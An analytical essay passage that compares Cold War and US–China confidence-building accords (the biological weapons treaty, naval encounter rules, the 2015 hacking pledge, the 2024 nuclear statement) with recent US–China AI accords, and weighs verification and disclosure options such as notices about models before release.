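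The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention prohibits developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It did not require members to declare their laboratories or past weapons programmes, and it provided for no inspectors. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes. These institutes and military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme.

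In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a weapons plant but had no right to visit it, and Moscow could veto any complaint to the UN Security Council. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. Two years later American and Russian scientists showed that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

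Without inspections, it was also hard to tell sound accusations from unsound ones. Reagan's 1984 message accused Moscow of violating this convention too, and his administration repeated the charge in a report published by the Reagan Library (1985). The administration was right that Moscow was breaking the convention, but in those years it also relied on evidence of "yellow rain", which it believed was a toxin that Soviet allies were spraying in Southeast Asia. Independent scientists later attributed most of the yellow spots to bee droppings.

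In 1986 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to send in yearly reports on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. Nobody checked the reports, and for the next three decades fewer than half the members filed one in a typical year. The Soviet Union filed reports while its secret weapons programme continued.

Negotiations on adding compulsory declarations and visits to the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention began in 1995. In July 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and companies' secrets. American biotechnology companies had far more to protect by then than in 1972. If AI follows the same pattern, governments that leave out disclosure now may face more opposition to it from their own industries later.

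### What Washington and Beijing have tried

In 1998 the two defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which Godek and Elmgren take as the model for their AI dialogue. China had rejected an agreement like the US–Soviet one because it implied hostility. The 1998 agreement obliges the two sides only to meet every year, with smaller working groups in between, and to talk about safety. It has no rules for ships or aircraft.

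The earlier accord did lead to something stronger. In late 2014 the two countries' defense ministries signed non-binding rules for encounters between their ships, and in 2015 they added rules for aircraft. According to an article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the 2014 text uses wording from the 1972 US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, including a rule against simulating attacks by aiming guns or radar at the other side. A separate memorandum on major military activities provides for voluntary exchanges but does not require either side to notify the other of anything.

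The new rules have not worked well. China refuses to apply them in waters it claims in the South China Sea, according to Alberque and colleagues, and dangerous encounters have continued. The maritime talks have also been unreliable. China postponed them indefinitely in 2021, then broke off all defence contacts in August 2022. High-level contact resumed after the presidents met in November 2023, and the maritime talks followed in 2024. The interruptions came during high tension over Taiwan, when the two militaries most needed to talk.

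In September 2015 Obama and Xi pledged that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking in order to help its companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, so it was much narrower than the deal "to stop hacking each other" that Rostoum remembered. Neither side had to disclose its operations. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years.

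But the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies, and by the summer of 2015 it was threatening sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the Chinese military and may have wanted tighter control over its hackers. In November 2018 a senior official of the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the pledge allowed, though he thought there was less hacking than before the pledge. A month later American prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers.

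Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits unofficial talks with laying the groundwork for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had convened experts to discuss AI and national security since 2019. Brookings is crediting its own project, and others credit the official talks in Geneva. Both accounts could be right, since Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* reports that the unofficial talks helped prepare the Geneva meeting.

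Brookings proposes extending the statement to conventional attacks on nuclear forces. It cites the Cuban missile crisis, when most of John F. Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet missile sites. Neither government has published a way to check what it has done to keep humans in control.

### What the accords that grew had in common

The table compares the nine precedents.

| Accord | Could the other side see a breach? | Regular meetings | Did the parties keep it? | What followed |
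|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | No | Yes | Better equipment |
| Nuclear accidents, 1971 | Launches yes, accidents only sometimes | When both agreed | Apparently | Notice of all long-range launches, 1988 |
| Incidents at sea, 1972 | Yes | Every year, with few gaps | Mostly | Protection for civilian ships; copies by other countries |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Rarely | A review about every five years | The Soviet Union did not | Voluntary reports, 1986; failed protocol, 2001 |
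| Helsinki notices, 1975 | For large exercises | Follow-up conferences | Unevenly | Inspections, 1986; data and limits, 1990 |
| Maritime consultations, 1998 | Yes | Every year, with long gaps | On and off | Rules for encounters, 2014 |
| Encounter rules, 2014–15 | Yes | Through the maritime consultations | In part | Nothing stronger so far |
| Commercial hacking, 2015 | Partly, from traces on victims' computers | Until 2017 | For a time | American charges of breach, 2018 |
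| Nuclear decisions, 2024 | No | No | Unknown | A broader but looser commitment at Shenzhen, 2026 |

The launch and exercise notices grew the most, and both covered activities that the other side could observe. As Darilek notes, European countries got used to announcing exercises that their neighbours would have found out about anyway. Such notices were easy to give and check, and they gave each side practice in telling a rival about its forces. Supporters of modest accords can therefore reasonably argue that disclosure may begin with things that are barely secret.

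Accords can fail even when breaches are visible. American crews film dangerous Chinese flights and security companies trace Chinese hackers, yet neither the accord on military encounters nor the one on hacking has held up well. The American and Soviet navies both feared a collision, but Alberque and colleagues think China wants a risk of incidents in disputed areas because it discourages American ships from coming. Beijing also worries that safer encounters would encourage Washington to take more risks near China's coast.

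Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, proposed an agreement modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. Drew Thompson, who once managed the Pentagon's military relations with China, replied that no memorandum would prevent an incident if Chinese pilots did not fly professionally. South China Morning Post's *Would a Cold War-style agreement help prevent China-US tensions from escalating?* reports the exchange.

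Regular meetings help when both governments keep holding them despite other disputes. Washington sent its officers to Moscow five months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and it postponed the 1985 review only from May to November after a Soviet soldier killed an American major in East Germany. Beijing has repeatedly cancelled military talks, which the Pentagon sees as a way to punish Washington.

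The Naval Institute article suggests that privacy matters too. The American and Soviet navies documented violations privately, and a Soviet admiral once admitted at a review that a pilot had broken the rules and would be punished. Now that militaries publish videos of each other's behaviour, a Chinese admiral is unlikely to make such an admission.

The AI dialogue has neither protection so far. Its first session was part of trade consultations, so a tariff dispute could interrupt it, and officials on each side tell the press what they think they have won.

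### Better relations may explain the progress

Governments often sign modest accords when their relations are already improving, and better relations also make stronger accords more likely. Modest accords can therefore appear to lead to stronger ones even when they have no effect. Take a hypothetical 100 pairs of rivals, 50 of them with improving relations. Of the improving pairs, 40 sign a modest accord, compared with 10 of the others. Suppose that 60 percent of the improving pairs and 10 percent of the others later reach a stronger accord, whether or not they signed a modest one. Then 25 of the 50 pairs that signed a modest accord would reach a stronger one, compared with 10 of the 50 that did not.

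In this example, 25 of the 50 pairs that signed a modest accord reach a stronger one, and so do 10 of the 50 that did not sign. A historian comparing the groups would conclude that modest accords raise the chance of a stronger one from 20 to 50 percent, although here they have no effect.

The Cold War record partly fits this warning. The agreements of 1971 to 1975 all date from détente, and both the Stockholm inspections and the 1988 launch notices depended on Gorbachev. Darilek thinks the European measures succeeded, but he says the cuts in conventional forces agreed in 1990 owed much more to the political revolutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, which had little to do with the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements. Still, he finds it hard to imagine the cuts coming before the two agreements.

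Other evidence suggests that the accords had some effect of their own. The mandate for the Stockholm conference dates from one of the worst periods of the Cold War, and its aim was to repair an existing system of notices. Without Helsinki, Gorbachev would have had no half-finished agreement to accept in 1986. A modest accord therefore most likely speeds up a stronger one once leaders want it, but nothing in these cases suggests that it makes them want one.

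The 2024 nuclear statement is an exception to the pattern, because it came four months after Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. The two countries were able to make a narrow promise while relations were bad, but it did not lead them to resume those talks before Biden left office.

### Which precedents the AI accords resemble

The dialogue and incident channel promised in September most resemble the 1998 maritime consultations. They give officials an occasion to talk but, unlike the 1971 agreement, do not specify what either side must tell the other. The two governments could bring their channel closer to the 1971 agreement by listing the incidents that must be reported, which would not require any capability disclosure.

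The commitments on human control are closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, since outsiders cannot see whether a government is keeping them. But the Soviet Union had a reason to cheat on that treaty, because a secret arsenal gave it a weapon that others had renounced, while Washington and Beijing already wanted humans to control nuclear launches. The Lima statement may therefore hold without verification. The Shenzhen commitment is less secure, because faster decisions can win battles and a commander might secretly take the human out of the decision to save time.

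The promise to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which Wang Yi announced in September, resembles the 2015 hacking pledge but is vaguer. In 2015 the two presidents named the act they were giving up, so investigators could look for it. "Misuse and abuse" could mean almost anything, so neither government could show that the other had broken the promise.

None of the 2026 accords resembles the Helsinki notices, which specified a number of troops and a deadline. The closest equivalent would be a threshold notice about a model its developer planned to publish. Foreign testers could check the notice within weeks of the release, much as NATO compared Soviet notices with what it saw of the exercises, and a wrong notice would give negotiators something specific to fix. Testers could not check a notice about a secret model this way, so the two governments would do better to begin with models due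 for publication.
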